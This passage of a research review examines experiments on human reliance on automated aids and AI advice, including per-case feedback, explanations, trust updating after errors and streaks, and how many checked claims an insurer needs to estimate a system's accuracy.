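Dzindolet's students made a single choice between their own answers and the aid's, whereas Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, measured reliance on every case. They had 80 students at Tel Aviv University act as quality inspectors. Each product was shown as a picture of vertical bars, which tended to be one length for intact products and another for faulty ones, though the lengths overlapped a lot. Half of the products were faulty. An alarm showed a red cue for "sort out" or a green cue for "pass", and the student made the final decision.

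Half of the students had a good alarm, whose cues were right 90% of the time, and the other half had a poor one, whose cues were right 70% of the time. Working alone, students made about 81% of decisions correctly (d′ = 1.79), so the good alarm was more accurate than they were and the poor one was less accurate. Half of the students in each group read "you were right" or "you were wrong" after each of the 200 decisions they made with the alarm. Because there were only two possible answers, they could also tell whether the alarm had been right.

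In the table below, d′ measures how well the student and the alarm together distinguished faulty products from intact ones. The shifts are how far students moved their threshold in the direction of each cue, compared with when they worked alone. The accuracy figures are calculated from d′, assuming students favoured neither answer overall.

| Alarm | Feedback | Shift after red cue | Shift after green cue | Joint d′ | Approximate accuracy |
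|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.48 | 89% |
| Good | No | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.00 | 84% |
| Poor | Yes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 79% |
| Poor | No | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.60 | 79% |

Students with the good alarm did almost as well as the alarm itself, which had a d′ of 2.6, when they received feedback, but without it they did not do significantly better than they had alone. Feedback made no difference for students with the poor alarm, who did worse than they had alone either way.

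Feedback therefore reduced under-reliance on the good alarm, but it did not teach students to ignore the poor one. If anything, it made them follow both alarms more. The experiment found no sign that this effect depended on the alarm's quality, but with only 20 students per group, it could have missed a moderate difference.

The "no feedback" groups received feedback during training, so the experiment compared continuing feedback with stopping it after training. Every student practised on 60 pictures alone and 80 with the alarm, and received feedback on all of them. After training, students rated their trust in the good alarm at 3.4 out of 5 and in the poor one at 2.5, so they had noticed the difference. Students with the good alarm had seen it give about 72 right cues out of 80, but still used it too little once the feedback stopped. An insurer that gives examiners feedback only during training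 may see the same underuse.

The improvement with the good alarm probably didn't come from reading the bars better. When students worked alone, those with feedback scored a d′ of 1.78 and those without scored 1.79. The improvement also didn't come with higher trust ratings. Wiczorek and Meyer write in their abstract that feedback raised trust, but in their analysis they found effects only on behaviour and on students' confidence in their decisions.

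### Whether following the poor alarm was a mistake

Wiczorek and Meyer argue that students should have ignored the poor alarm, because it was less accurate than they were. But a less accurate source can still be useful if its errors are unrelated to one's own. A student who can barely decide between "faulty" and "intact" should let even a poor alarm settle the matter. In signal detection theory, the best shift in the threshold is

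shift = ln[p / (1 − p)] / d′

where p is the share of the alarm's cues that are right and d′ is the student's own sensitivity. With a d′ of 1.79, the best shift is about 1.2 for the good alarm and 0.5 for the poor one. By this standard, students who received feedback followed both alarms by roughly the right amount, while those who didn't receive it generally followed them too little.

Yet if students had kept their original sensitivity and made these shifts, the poor alarm should have raised their joint d′ to about 2.0. It was only 1.6, so something besides overusing the alarm may have lowered their performance. The alarm may have been wrong on the same pictures that misled the students, in which case the best shift would have been smaller than 0.5. Students may have looked less carefully once they had an alarm. They may also have been tired, because they always judged 60 pictures alone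 before judging 200 with the alarm. No group judged those last 200 pictures without an alarm, so the experiment can't separate these possibilities.

The evidence that feedback failed to help students with the poor alarm is therefore stronger than the evidence that they relied on the alarm too much. Either way, an insurer whose system is less accurate than its examiners shouldn't expect feedback after each case to make up for the difference.

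### Whether people are trying to be good teammates

Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that students underused the good alarm and followed the poor one for the same reason. Students may have seen themselves and the alarm as a team, and felt that both should contribute. The researchers compare this with earlier findings on advice between people, in which even experts accepted about 20% of the advice from novices.

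They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they neither asked students about their motives nor varied who was responsible for the decision. A wish to contribute doesn't obviously explain why feedback should make students follow an alarm more. It doesn't fit Dzindolet's experiments well either, since most of those students chose to give the aid no part in earning the reward. The competition that Beck and colleagues describe fits that choice better, although it can't explain why anyone would follow a poor alarm.

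A simpler possibility, which requires no theory about teammates or rivals, is that people adjust too little. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research in which people moved their threshold toward an aid's answer, but by less than they should have. This matches the small shifts that students made without feedback. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's discrimination, and they note that people in other recent studies fell well short of the best results they could have achieved with an aid.

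Wiczorek and Meyer expected people to follow the alarm when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. Students' confidence after working alone did not predict how much they followed the alarm. Their trust in the alarm after training predicted how much they followed its green cues, with a correlation of 0.31. However, this calculation combined students who had the better alarm with those who had the worse one, so it may show only that students trusted and used the better alarm more.

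An experiment could test the teammate explanation by keeping the alarm and the feedback the same and changing the student's role. Some students would be responsible for every decision, while others would step in only when they thought the alarm was wrong. Students should overrule the alarm less often in the second role if they were trying to contribute their share, but the role should make no difference if they were adjusting too little.

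### How much people learn from each case

Even when people see the correct answer after every case, they may not change their view of the AI. In the multi-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people's estimates of the AI's accuracy moved only about half as far as an ideal learner's. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the same 7,200 cases and found that 67% of the estimates didn't change after feedback. The estimates that did change moved, on average, about 95% as far as an ideal learner's. People were more likely to change their estimate when the result differed more from what they expected.

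This may look as if people ignored two-thirds of the feedback, but the ideal changes were often tiny. The researchers' model of ideal learning gives the change after each case as

change = (result − current estimate) / (n + t)

where the result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, n is the number of past cases that the person's initial belief is worth, and t is the number of cases seen so far. Suppose the current estimate is 60% and n is 10. After the first case, a right answer should raise the estimate by 3.6 points and a wrong one should lower it by 5.5. By the tenth case, the same results should change it by only 2 and 3 points. Someone who gives estimates in round numbers might not report a change that small. Looking only at the estimates that moved also leaves out the smallest changes, which makes those steps look larger. Biswas and colleagues therefore don't treat the unchanged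 estimates as proof that people failed to learn.

The formula also shows that errors should sometimes count for more than successes. If an examiner believes that a system is right 90% of the time, an error should change their estimate nine times as much as a success. Only a larger change would be an overreaction. Few people could do this arithmetic in their heads after every claim, but software can keep the system's score and show it next to the latest result.

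### Comparing feedback on each case with totals

Researchers have rarely compared case-level feedback with summaries of performance, and few, if any, such comparisons seem to date from 2025 or 2026. In 2001, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues suggested that feedback after every trial might make people more responsive to an aid's accuracy than a figure given early in the task would, and they called for research on this. Jones and colleagues compared case-level feedback with no feedback. Anthis and colleagues showed all participants both the individual cases and a summary, and Biswas and colleagues gave all participants feedback on each case.

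Other recent experiments leave the same gap. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people learning to classify images of cells received feedback after each image. After each set of 50, they also saw their chance of winning a bonus based on their performance, so the experiment can't show which kind of feedback helped them. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which studied AI recommendations without feedback, leaves it to future research to compare feedback on the correct answer with feedback on the AI's accuracy.

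A small experiment suggests that people who see only a total score may misjudge which decisions caused a bad result. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people play a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one recommending how many aircraft to use for defence and the other how many to use for attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and received a final score. After a bad game, they often failed to identify which decisions had caused the problem and blamed the wrong adviser.

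No group received feedback on each decision, so the experiment doesn't show that such feedback would have helped. The decisions also affected one another, unlike decisions on separate insurance claims. Still, an examiner who uses one system to detect fraud and another to estimate repair costs could have a similar problem, because a falling total would show that something was wrong but not which system to trust less.

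A better comparison would give four groups the same cases and the same AI. One group would receive no feedback, one would see totals after every 20 cases, one would see the correct answer after each case, and one would see both. Researchers would need to repeat this with an AI that is better than the participants and one that is worse, since feedback affected performance differently with Wiczorek and Meyer's two alarms. They would also need to report separately how often participants accepted right and wrong outputs.

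Until someone runs that experiment, the choice depends on whether examiners can learn anything from an individual error. If the system got a claim wrong because it missed a date on an invoice, showing the examiner that claim may help them catch the next such error. If nothing in the file could have revealed the error, the examiner can learn only that the system sometimes fails. They could learn that from a total, which wouldn't make that one failure so memorable.

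## Pairing case results with explanations of the AI's output

Examiners might learn more from the system's errors if they also saw the reason for each mark. Suppose the system marks 40 claims "refuse", citing conflicting documents for 20 and the claimant's past claims for the other 20. Investigations confirm 19 of the marks based on documents but only 11 of those based on past claims. Examiners who see only the outcomes learn that "refuse" marks are right 75% of the time, and those who see only the reasons may find both kinds convincing. Examiners who see both can work out that the marks are right 95% of the time when based on documents but only 55% of the time when based on past claims.

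If people learn this way, the combined effect of explanations and case-level feedback should be greater than the sum of their separate effects, which is called an interaction. A large randomised experiment found no interaction, but a comparison across 74 studies suggests a large one. Both concern explanations of how the AI reached its answer, unlike Dzindolet's explanation of why an aid might make mistakes.

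### A randomised experiment on speed dates

In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (2021), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues ran the same experiment with 800 people from one recruitment site and 711 from another. Participants read about 12 couples who had met at a speed-dating event, then estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. On a second pass, they saw an AI's estimate for each couple and could revise their own. Only the last ten couples counted. The AI was right about 79% of the time and was more accurate than participants on average.

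Some participants saw only the AI's estimate. Others also saw a bar chart, the same for every couple, of the factors that most influenced the AI's estimates overall. The rest saw the estimate with a chart of the factors behind that couple's estimate. Three of the six groups learned after each revised estimate whether the couple had wanted a second date.

Among people who saw no chart, feedback raised the weight of advice (how far people moved towards the AI's estimate) by about 0.3 standard deviations at both sites. The charts raised it by only 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations, and most of those increases could be due to chance. Feedback and the charts did not detectably change each other's effects.

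The accuracy results look similar. The table shows how much people's average error fell after they saw the AI's estimates. Error is the distance between a person's estimate and the outcome (100% for a second date, 0% for none).

| Explanation | Fall in error without feedback | Fall in error with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 18.5% |
| Same chart for every couple | 17.0% | 22.1% |
| Chart for the particular couple | 15.8% | 21.4% |

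Feedback added about four points without a chart and five or six with one. This difference is in the direction an interaction would produce, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

Even the benefit of feedback alone is less certain than the table suggests. It was clear at the first site but could be due to chance at the second. The first site's screen showed the outcome and a score for the participant and the AI on each couple, while the second site's showed only the outcome. That might explain the difference, but the recruits and the rest of the screen also differed.

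The benefit also depends on how one measures error. If a couple has a 70% chance of wanting a second date, the best estimate is 70%, yet someone who says 100% will have a smaller average absolute error (30 points instead of 42). Squaring the errors removes this advantage of exaggerating, and Ahn and colleagues paid participants according to squared error. On that measure, feedback made no detectable difference at either site. The researchers found that feedback led people to give more extreme estimates, possibly without making them better informed.

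The researchers had originally planned to measure how well each person's estimates separated couples who wanted a second date from those who didn't, which is closer to discrimination. With feedback, this score rose at the first site and fell at the second, although the fall could be due to chance. They set the measure aside because it was unstable with ten couples per person.

They also excluded estimates that started within 15 points of the AI's, rather than the planned 5, which left about 9,400 of 15,110 estimates. The effect of feedback on reliance held with every cut-off they tried. In the 2024 conference version of the paper, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn and colleagues drew the same conclusions from the same 1,511 participants.

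### A comparison of 74 studies

The evidence that case results and explanations interact comes from a reanalysis of *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The original study collected 106 experiments from 74 papers and made 370 comparisons between people working with an AI and either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Researchers use "synergy" to mean an improvement over the better of the two.

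To combine scores from different tasks, they used Hedges' g:

g = J × (average score of people with AI − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary within the groups, and J is a correction factor slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. If the system alone gets 80 of 100 claims right, examiners using it average 83, and the standard deviation is 10, g is about 0.3. If the examiners average 77 instead, g is about −0.3.

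Across all the comparisons, people with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23), but better than people alone (g = 0.64). An automated successor on generative AI, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 mostly newer papers and shows the same pattern (−0.35 and 0.53).

Explanations made no detectable difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, using AI improved people's performance over working alone by more in studies where the AI's output came with explanations, but this comparison was exploratory and the studies differed in many other ways.

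Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that these averages are low because most experiments give people no chance to learn. This is a revised version of *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. They went back to the 74 studies and found that only ten had given feedback on the main task. None had randomly assigned some people to receive it and others not. Their estimates of synergy, with 95% credible intervals, were:

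| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

The 95% credible interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, so people who had both may have done no better than the stronger of the two alone. A 95% credible interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, given the data and the assumptions of the statistical model. The estimate comes from 24 comparisons in five papers.

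Among studies with explanations, the evidence is stronger that those with feedback had higher synergy. The difference was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. The Bayes factor was 21, meaning the results were 21 times as likely if feedback was associated with a difference in synergy as if it wasn't. If the two hypotheses began with even odds, the probability of a link is now about 95%. Among studies without explanations, the Bayes factor was 0.59, which is slight evidence against a link.

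These figures come from two separate analyses, so neither Bayes factor tests the interaction between feedback and explanations. Feedback was associated with a difference of about 0.6 in studies with explanations and 0.1 in those without, but the interval around the larger figure includes the smaller one.

### What else differed between the studies

A Bayes factor of 21 also can't show that feedback caused the difference. Studies that gave feedback may have had higher synergy for other reasons, most likely how well people performed compared with the AI. In the 2024 analysis, g for synergy was 0.46 when people alone outperformed the AI and −0.54 when the AI outperformed them. That gap is larger than the one Berger and colleagues found for feedback.

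The experiment by Cabrera and colleagues illustrates this because it used the same procedure for each task. On birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. On hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and the two together 69%, which was less than the AI's 73%.

Three of the tasks that combined explanations with feedback come from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). Online workers judged 50 beer or book reviews, or answered 20 questions from the law school admission test, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. On the review tasks, they also paid workers a bonus for accuracy above what the AI could reach alone.

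On the beer reviews, workers who saw the AI's answer and confidence but no explanation were right 89% of the time, which was better than either the AI (84%) or people alone (82%). Workers who also saw explanations, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, were right 88% of the time.

The other two tasks gave similar results. Based on the test statistics, highlighting or explaining the AI's chosen answer changed accuracy by an average of 0.02 standard deviations across the three tasks, give or take 0.16. The comparison between studies implies a benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations once people have feedback. But workers without explanations saw the AI's confidence, which may have given them much of the information an explanation would.

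*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), another of the five papers, had no such confidence score. In the study, 300 online workers predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, with feedback after each of 50 cases. Adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not detectably improve accuracy or help workers tell right predictions from wrong ones. Of the 200 workers who saw the AI's predictions, only 14 scored higher than the AI, and ten of those 14 had received no explanations.

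These two papers are better evidence on explanations than the comparison between studies, because their participants were randomly assigned to see explanations or not. If feedback were enough to make explanations useful, they should have helped these participants.

To check for other causes, Berger and colleagues added each characteristic from the 2024 analysis to their model in turn, and feedback was associated with higher synergy every time. But this doesn't show how much the difference shrank, and adding characteristics one at a time can't account for the combined effect of several. The researchers now describe their results as correlational and call for experiments.

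### How the randomised experiment could have missed an interaction

Participants in the speed-dating experiment had little chance to learn. By the last couple they had seen at most 11 outcomes, whereas Bansal's reviewers saw 49. Speed dates are also hard to learn from, because a couple may decline a second date even if the AI was right to give them a 70% chance. When following the AI had made their estimate worse, people with feedback relied on it less for the next couple, possibly in reaction to bad luck, and their errors grew.

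The charts were also a weak test. One was identical for every couple, so it could not help participants tell a good estimate from a bad one. The other varied, but to benefit from it, participants would have had to notice that the AI did worse when it relied on, for example, shared interests, and they saw only a few couples of that kind.

The choice of outcome measure explains less of the conflict. Ahn and colleagues found no interaction in either weight of advice or accuracy. Measuring synergy instead would not have changed this, because all their groups saw the same couples and the same AI, so every group would have been compared with the same baseline score.

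The difference in units makes the conflict look sharper than it is. Ahn and colleagues measured effects against the variation in single estimates, whereas g is generally based on the variation in people's average scores. Because chance errors partly cancel out, averages over ten unrelated cases vary about a third as much as single estimates, which makes the same effect look about three times as large. The combined results from the two sites are consistent with an interaction of about 0.15 on the researchers' scale, or nearly 0.5 on the scale of g, which is about the size the comparison between studies suggests.

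An interaction of 0.5 is therefore still possible, but most of the difference between the studies probably comes from the tasks and the relative skill of people and AI. An insurer shouldn't pay for explanations on the assumption that feedback will make them useful.

Some explanations may also be worth having because they let people check the AI's claims. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which reliance depended more on whether people could verify a claim themselves than on whether they had an explanation. An examiner can check an invoice date against the file, but nobody can do the same for a chart that gives attractiveness a weight of 12%. If the system records a reason for each mark, software can also count how often each reason led to a right mark and report accuracy by kind of case, so examiners don't have to work out for themselves which reasons go with wrong marks.

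### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would randomly assign people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither, with the same cases and the same AI for all four groups. The AI should be about as accurate as the participants but make different mistakes, so that participants can benefit from judging when to rely on it. Each person would need to see a few hundred cases over several days, and only the last 50 or so should count toward the results, since the aim is to measure what people have learned by then.

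The researchers should also vary whether participants can learn anything from the explanations. For half of the participants, the AI's errors would cluster around certain reasons, as they did with the claimants' past claims. For the other half, every reason would be equally reliable. To detect an interaction of 0.5 four times out of five, the study would need about 500 people for each version, or about 2,000 for an interaction half that size.

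If people learn by matching reasons to outcomes, the group that gets both explanations and feedback should gain more in d′ than the separate effects of the two combined, but only in the version where the errors cluster. If explanations merely persuade, people who see them should accept more right outputs and more wrong ones in both versions, with little change in d′.

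## How many checked cases are enough

An insurer that wants to give examiners any of these figures has to check some claims first, and every check costs money. If it checks too few, the system's accuracy stays uncertain no matter how well examiners use the results. Examiners may also learn less from the results than they could, in which case checking more claims won't help. The insurer can calculate how precisely a sample of a given size estimates accuracy, but finding out how much examiners learn from the results requires experiments.

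### The margin of error of one figure

Suppose the insurer checks n claims, chosen at random, and the system is right on a share p of all claims. By chance, its share of right marks in the sample will differ somewhat from p. The standard error is the typical size of that difference:

standard error = √[p × (1 − p) / n]

In about 95 samples out of 100, the share of correct claims in the sample lies within 1.96 standard errors of the system's true accuracy. For a system that is right on 90% of claims, the standard error after 20 checked claims is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20) = 0.067, so the margin is about 13 percentage points either way. After 200 claims, the margin is about 4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many claims, so a margin of 2 points would need about 860.

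The formula is only a rough guide for small samples. If the system is right on 18 of 20 claims, the formula puts its accuracy between 77% and 103%. The Wilson interval, a standard correction, gives 70% to 97%. Both ranges include 80%, so the insurer can't tell from 20 claims whether the system is better than an examiner who is right on 80%.

Measuring accuracy on each kind of case requires enough checked cases of each kind. If the 200 checked claims include only 20 injury claims and the system is right on 12 of them, its accuracy on injury claims is 60%, give or take 21 points. If the insurer instead checked 100 injury claims and 100 windscreen claims, the margins would be about 10 points for injury claims and 4 for windscreen claims. To get the overall accuracy, the insurer would then have to weight the two accuracy figures by the real mix of claims.

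An examiner's over-reliance is even harder to measure, because only the system's errors count. Among 200 claims, a 90% accurate system makes about 20 errors. If the examiner accepts ten of them, the over-reliance rate is 50%, give or take 22 points. The insurer would need about 960 claims to reduce that margin to 10 points.

### Errors too rare to see

Some systems fail so rarely that most overseers have little experience of failure. If a system is wrong on 1% of claims and each examiner checks 100, about 37% of examiners will see no errors (0.99¹⁰⁰), 37% will see exactly one, and 26% will see two or more. Colleagues who work with the same system can therefore form quite different opinions of it even if they all reason well.

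A clean record still puts a limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is e, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − e) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so e ≈ 3/n. After 100 claims without an error, the insurer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. It would need 300 such claims to be equally confident that the rate is below about 1%. This holds only if someone has checked the claims against the correct answers, since unnoticed errors would be counted as correct.

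Pooling the examiners' results solves much of the problem. Ten examiners with 100 checked claims each have 1,000 between them, and a system with a 1% error rate would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of making no errors on those claims. The insurer should show every examiner the pooled figure for the system and use each examiner's own sample only to estimate that examiner's accuracy.

### Finding out who is more accurate

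To decide whose judgment to follow, an examiner needs to know which of the two is better, and that takes more cases than people might expect. Suppose the system is right on 90% of claims, the examiner is right on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. Claims that both get right add one point to each score, and claims that both get wrong add nothing to either. Neither kind changes the difference between the scores, so only claims that exactly one of them gets right carry information:

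only the system is right: 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of claims

only the examiner is right: 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of claims

These make up 26% of all claims, and the system wins 18/26, or 69%, of them. The insurer then has to show that this share differs from the 50% it would expect if the two were equally good. The number of such claims it needs is

m = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.69 × 0.31)]² / (0.69 − 0.5)² ≈ 50

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Because only 26% of claims are of this kind, the insurer needs about 195 claims in all. A sample of 20 claims would include only about five of this kind. Even if the system did better than the examiner on all five, a five-to-zero split in one direction or the other would occur about 6% of the time if the two were equally good.

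The number of claims needed rises steeply as the examiner's accuracy approaches the system's. If the examiner is right on 85% of claims and the system on 90%, it takes about 680 claims to show that the system is better. Shared errors reduce the number needed. If the system and the 80% examiner are both wrong on the same 7% of claims, instead of the 2% expected from unrelated errors, about 110 claims are enough. However, shared errors also make the examiner less useful as a check on the system.

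If a claim has only two possible answers and the human and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. The insurer can therefore record both judgments on 195 claims and obtain the correct answers only for the 50 or so on which they disagree. Those answers will show which of the two is more accurate, but not how accurate either is, because the errors they share are all in the claims they agree on, which the insurer hasn't checked.

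### What people could have learned in the experiments

Most of the experiments gave people far fewer cases than these calculations require. The table shows the margin of error for each number of cases, assuming the AI is 90% accurate.

| Experiment | Outcomes behind each person's feedback | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | 4 | Too few for the formula |
| Biswas and colleagues | 10 per task | ±19 points |
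| Ahn and colleagues | at most 11 before the last case | ±18 points |
| Yin and colleagues | 20 | ±13 points |
| Bansal and colleagues (reviews) | 50 | ±8 points |
| Dzindolet and colleagues | about 200 | ±4 points |

Four conversations were enough for Jones's students because the advisers they compared were either always right or always wrong. An adviser with 70% accuracy would give four right answers in a row 24% of the time, and one with 90% accuracy would do so 66% of the time. The experiment shows that people react to a short record, but they could not have learned from four answers to distinguish a mediocre adviser from a good one.

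The students in Dzindolet's study had much better evidence. Those who ignored an aid that was clearly better than they were had seen about as many cases as it takes to tell an 80% accurate source from a 90% accurate one, so a lack of data probably wasn't the main reason they ignored it.

Small samples also put a kinder light on the people who bid for the diagram tool tested by Anthis and colleagues. Their bids for the best and worst versions differed by only 6 cents, not the 20 cents that the success rates implied, but ten attempts are weak evidence. Added up over c successes and f failures, the formula for ideal learning that Biswas and colleagues use becomes

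estimate = (S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

where p₀ is the person's initial estimate and S is the number of cases that it is worth. Someone whose initial belief is worth ten cases should value the better tool at only 10 cents more. A 6-cent difference would be right for someone whose belief is worth about 23 cases, which is not absurd for an adult who has used similar tools before.

In the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, some people learned from ten cases. Those who changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy at least once began a task about 31 percentage points off and finished 21 points off. Those who never changed their estimate in 30 cases stayed about 30 points off. They had as much reason to revise it as the first group, because the results they saw differed just as much from their expectations.

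### How much one failure counts against one success

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) tracked people's trust in an automated aid case by case. Seventy-five adults, mostly in their twenties, memorised pictures and then tried to pick out the familiar picture in each of 40 pairs. For each pair, they chose alone, saw the aid's recommendation, chose again and learned whether their final answer was right. They then rated their trust in the aid on a scale later converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

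| First answer | Aid | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure lowered trust nearly three times as much as a success raised it. This imbalance may be reasonable, although Yang and colleagues treat people's adjustments as only partly rational. An ideal learner who believes that an aid is right 73% of the time would show a ratio of 2.7, almost exactly the ratio in the table. By the last pair, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 in the three groups, in the same order as the aid's reliability. A trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy, so the match with the ideal learner could be a coincidence, but the results can be explained without assuming that people overreact to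 failure.

The differences between kinds of failure are harder to justify. When participants had been right at first, the aid lost 5.0 points for a wrong recommendation they followed and 3.7 for one they didn't, even though it had made the same mistake in both situations. An examiner who catches most of a system's errors may therefore judge it too leniently, because those errors did no harm.

The aid's success counted for more when the participant's first answer had been wrong (+1.9) than when it had been right (+1.2). This makes sense for someone deciding whether to rely on the aid, because a case that only the aid gets right is evidence that the aid is more accurate than they are.

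These are ratings, whereas *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) measured what people did. Eighty-eight participants, mostly students, played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors for money against other people, with advice from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's play. In each round, they made a choice, saw the advice and could then switch. They rejected about half of the advice that contradicted their first choice.

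When players had followed the algorithm's advice, they rejected the next piece of advice 21% of the time after a win and 33% of the time after a loss. They were also more likely to reject it after a draw than after a win. When they had overruled the algorithm, however, they rejected the next piece of advice about equally often after a win (55%) and a draw (56%), and less often after a loss (39%).

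Gill and colleagues conclude that early errors make people less willing to follow the algorithm, but their evidence that early successes matter is stronger. Players who saw more winning recommendations in the first five rounds tended to reject advice that contradicted them less often later (a correlation of −0.29). The number of losing recommendations in those rounds did not reliably predict later rejection (0.14), and the link became clear only when losses were counted over the first 15 rounds (0.22) or 20 (0.31). In this task at least, the first few errors mattered less than research on algorithm aversion would suggest.

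Players also had little chance of learning how good the advice was. Always following it would have raised their chance of winning a round from 31% to 35%, but a win rate over 50 rounds is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, three times that advantage. The gap in rejection rates between players who often rejected advice and those who seldom did widened as the game went on, as one might expect if people are reacting to luck and their own first impressions.

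### Reactions to streaks

If an AI's accuracy is constant and its errors are unrelated, six right answers out of eight are equally good evidence of its accuracy whether the errors came first or last. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, tested whether people ignore the order. They showed 900 online participants 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and analysed the answers of 810. Some participants read that the sequences came from an AI model predicting share prices, others that they came from human forecasters or from dice. After each sequence, participants decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success.

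People counted on the AI's next prediction about 80% of the time when it had been right five or six times out of eight, and just over 20% of the time when it had been right two or three times. The figures for human forecasters were similar, although one analysis found that people reacted slightly more strongly to humans. For dice, the range was only about 40% to 65%.

Participants only had to say which outcome was more likely, so even weak evidence should be enough to change their answers. That may explain why their response to eight cases looks large, even though six successes out of eight are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 41% to 93%. The experiment doesn't show that they believed the AI's accuracy to be 80%.

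The order of the AI's successes had little effect. People were, if anything, slightly less likely to count on the AI's next prediction when the successes came late than when the same successes came early. They expected a reversal much more strongly from dice than from the AI. Giving old and new results equal weight is right for a system that never changes, but an examiner who does this will be slow to notice when a system has just got worse.

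### When the AI's accuracy changes

An insurer's system can get worse because claims change, or better because the supplier updates it. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave people a chance to notice such a change by showing them the correct answer after every case. Eighty online workers judged whether each of 300 images contained more orange or more blue pixels, with an automated assistant recommending an answer. For one group, the assistant's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, with 50 images at each level. For the other, it fell from 100% to 50%.

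Both groups saw the same average accuracy, but the group that started with the perfect assistant reported more trust in it throughout. Neither group's trust changed detectably as the accuracy changed. By the end, one group had just seen 50 correct recommendations in a row and the other had seen 50 that were no more accurate than coin tosses, so the samples were large enough to reveal the change. Either people didn't notice it or their ratings didn't reflect it.

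The experiment provides less evidence about reliance, which the researchers inferred from performance. Workers' accuracy rose and fell with the assistant's, more steeply in the group that started with a perfect assistant. The same pattern would appear if workers never adjusted their reliance. Someone who accepts 90% of recommendations regardless of quality will be right 90% of the time with a perfect assistant and 50% of the time with one that guesses. Someone who accepts 70% will range only from 70% to 50%. The steeper slope therefore suggests that workers who started with a perfect assistant accepted more of its recommendations, including later ones that were no better than guesses.

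First impressions mattered much less in Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiments, where a score from 20 cases largely overrode the accuracy figure people had read beforehand. Those workers saw a total, whereas Holland and Neyedli's had to keep count themselves. The tasks differ too much to prove that this explains the different results, but Biswas and colleagues also suggest testing cumulative summaries where individual results fail to change people's estimates.

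Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, studied a temporary decline in the accuracy of advice. They asked 131 people, some in a laboratory and some online, to sort images into two types. The images were either geometric shapes that followed a hidden rule or pictures that were real or computer-generated. Participants sorted 216 images alone and, on a later day, with advice that they believed came from an AI. The advice was about 90% accurate for 72 images, fell to 75%, 60% and then 45% over the next 72, and returned to 90% for the last 72. The researchers do not mention giving feedback on whether answers in these trials were right.

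People's ability to tell the two types of image apart fell from a d′ of 2.0 to about 1.35 when the advice got worse, then returned to 2.0. Constant rates of accepting right and wrong advice would produce nearly the same pattern, so the recovery doesn't show that people adapted. Over the whole session, participants accepted 86% of right advice and 45% of wrong advice. At those rates, their d′ would have been about 1.9 when the advice was good and 1.2 when it was bad. The period of bad advice seems to have made them neither more reluctant to accept advice nor better at checking it.

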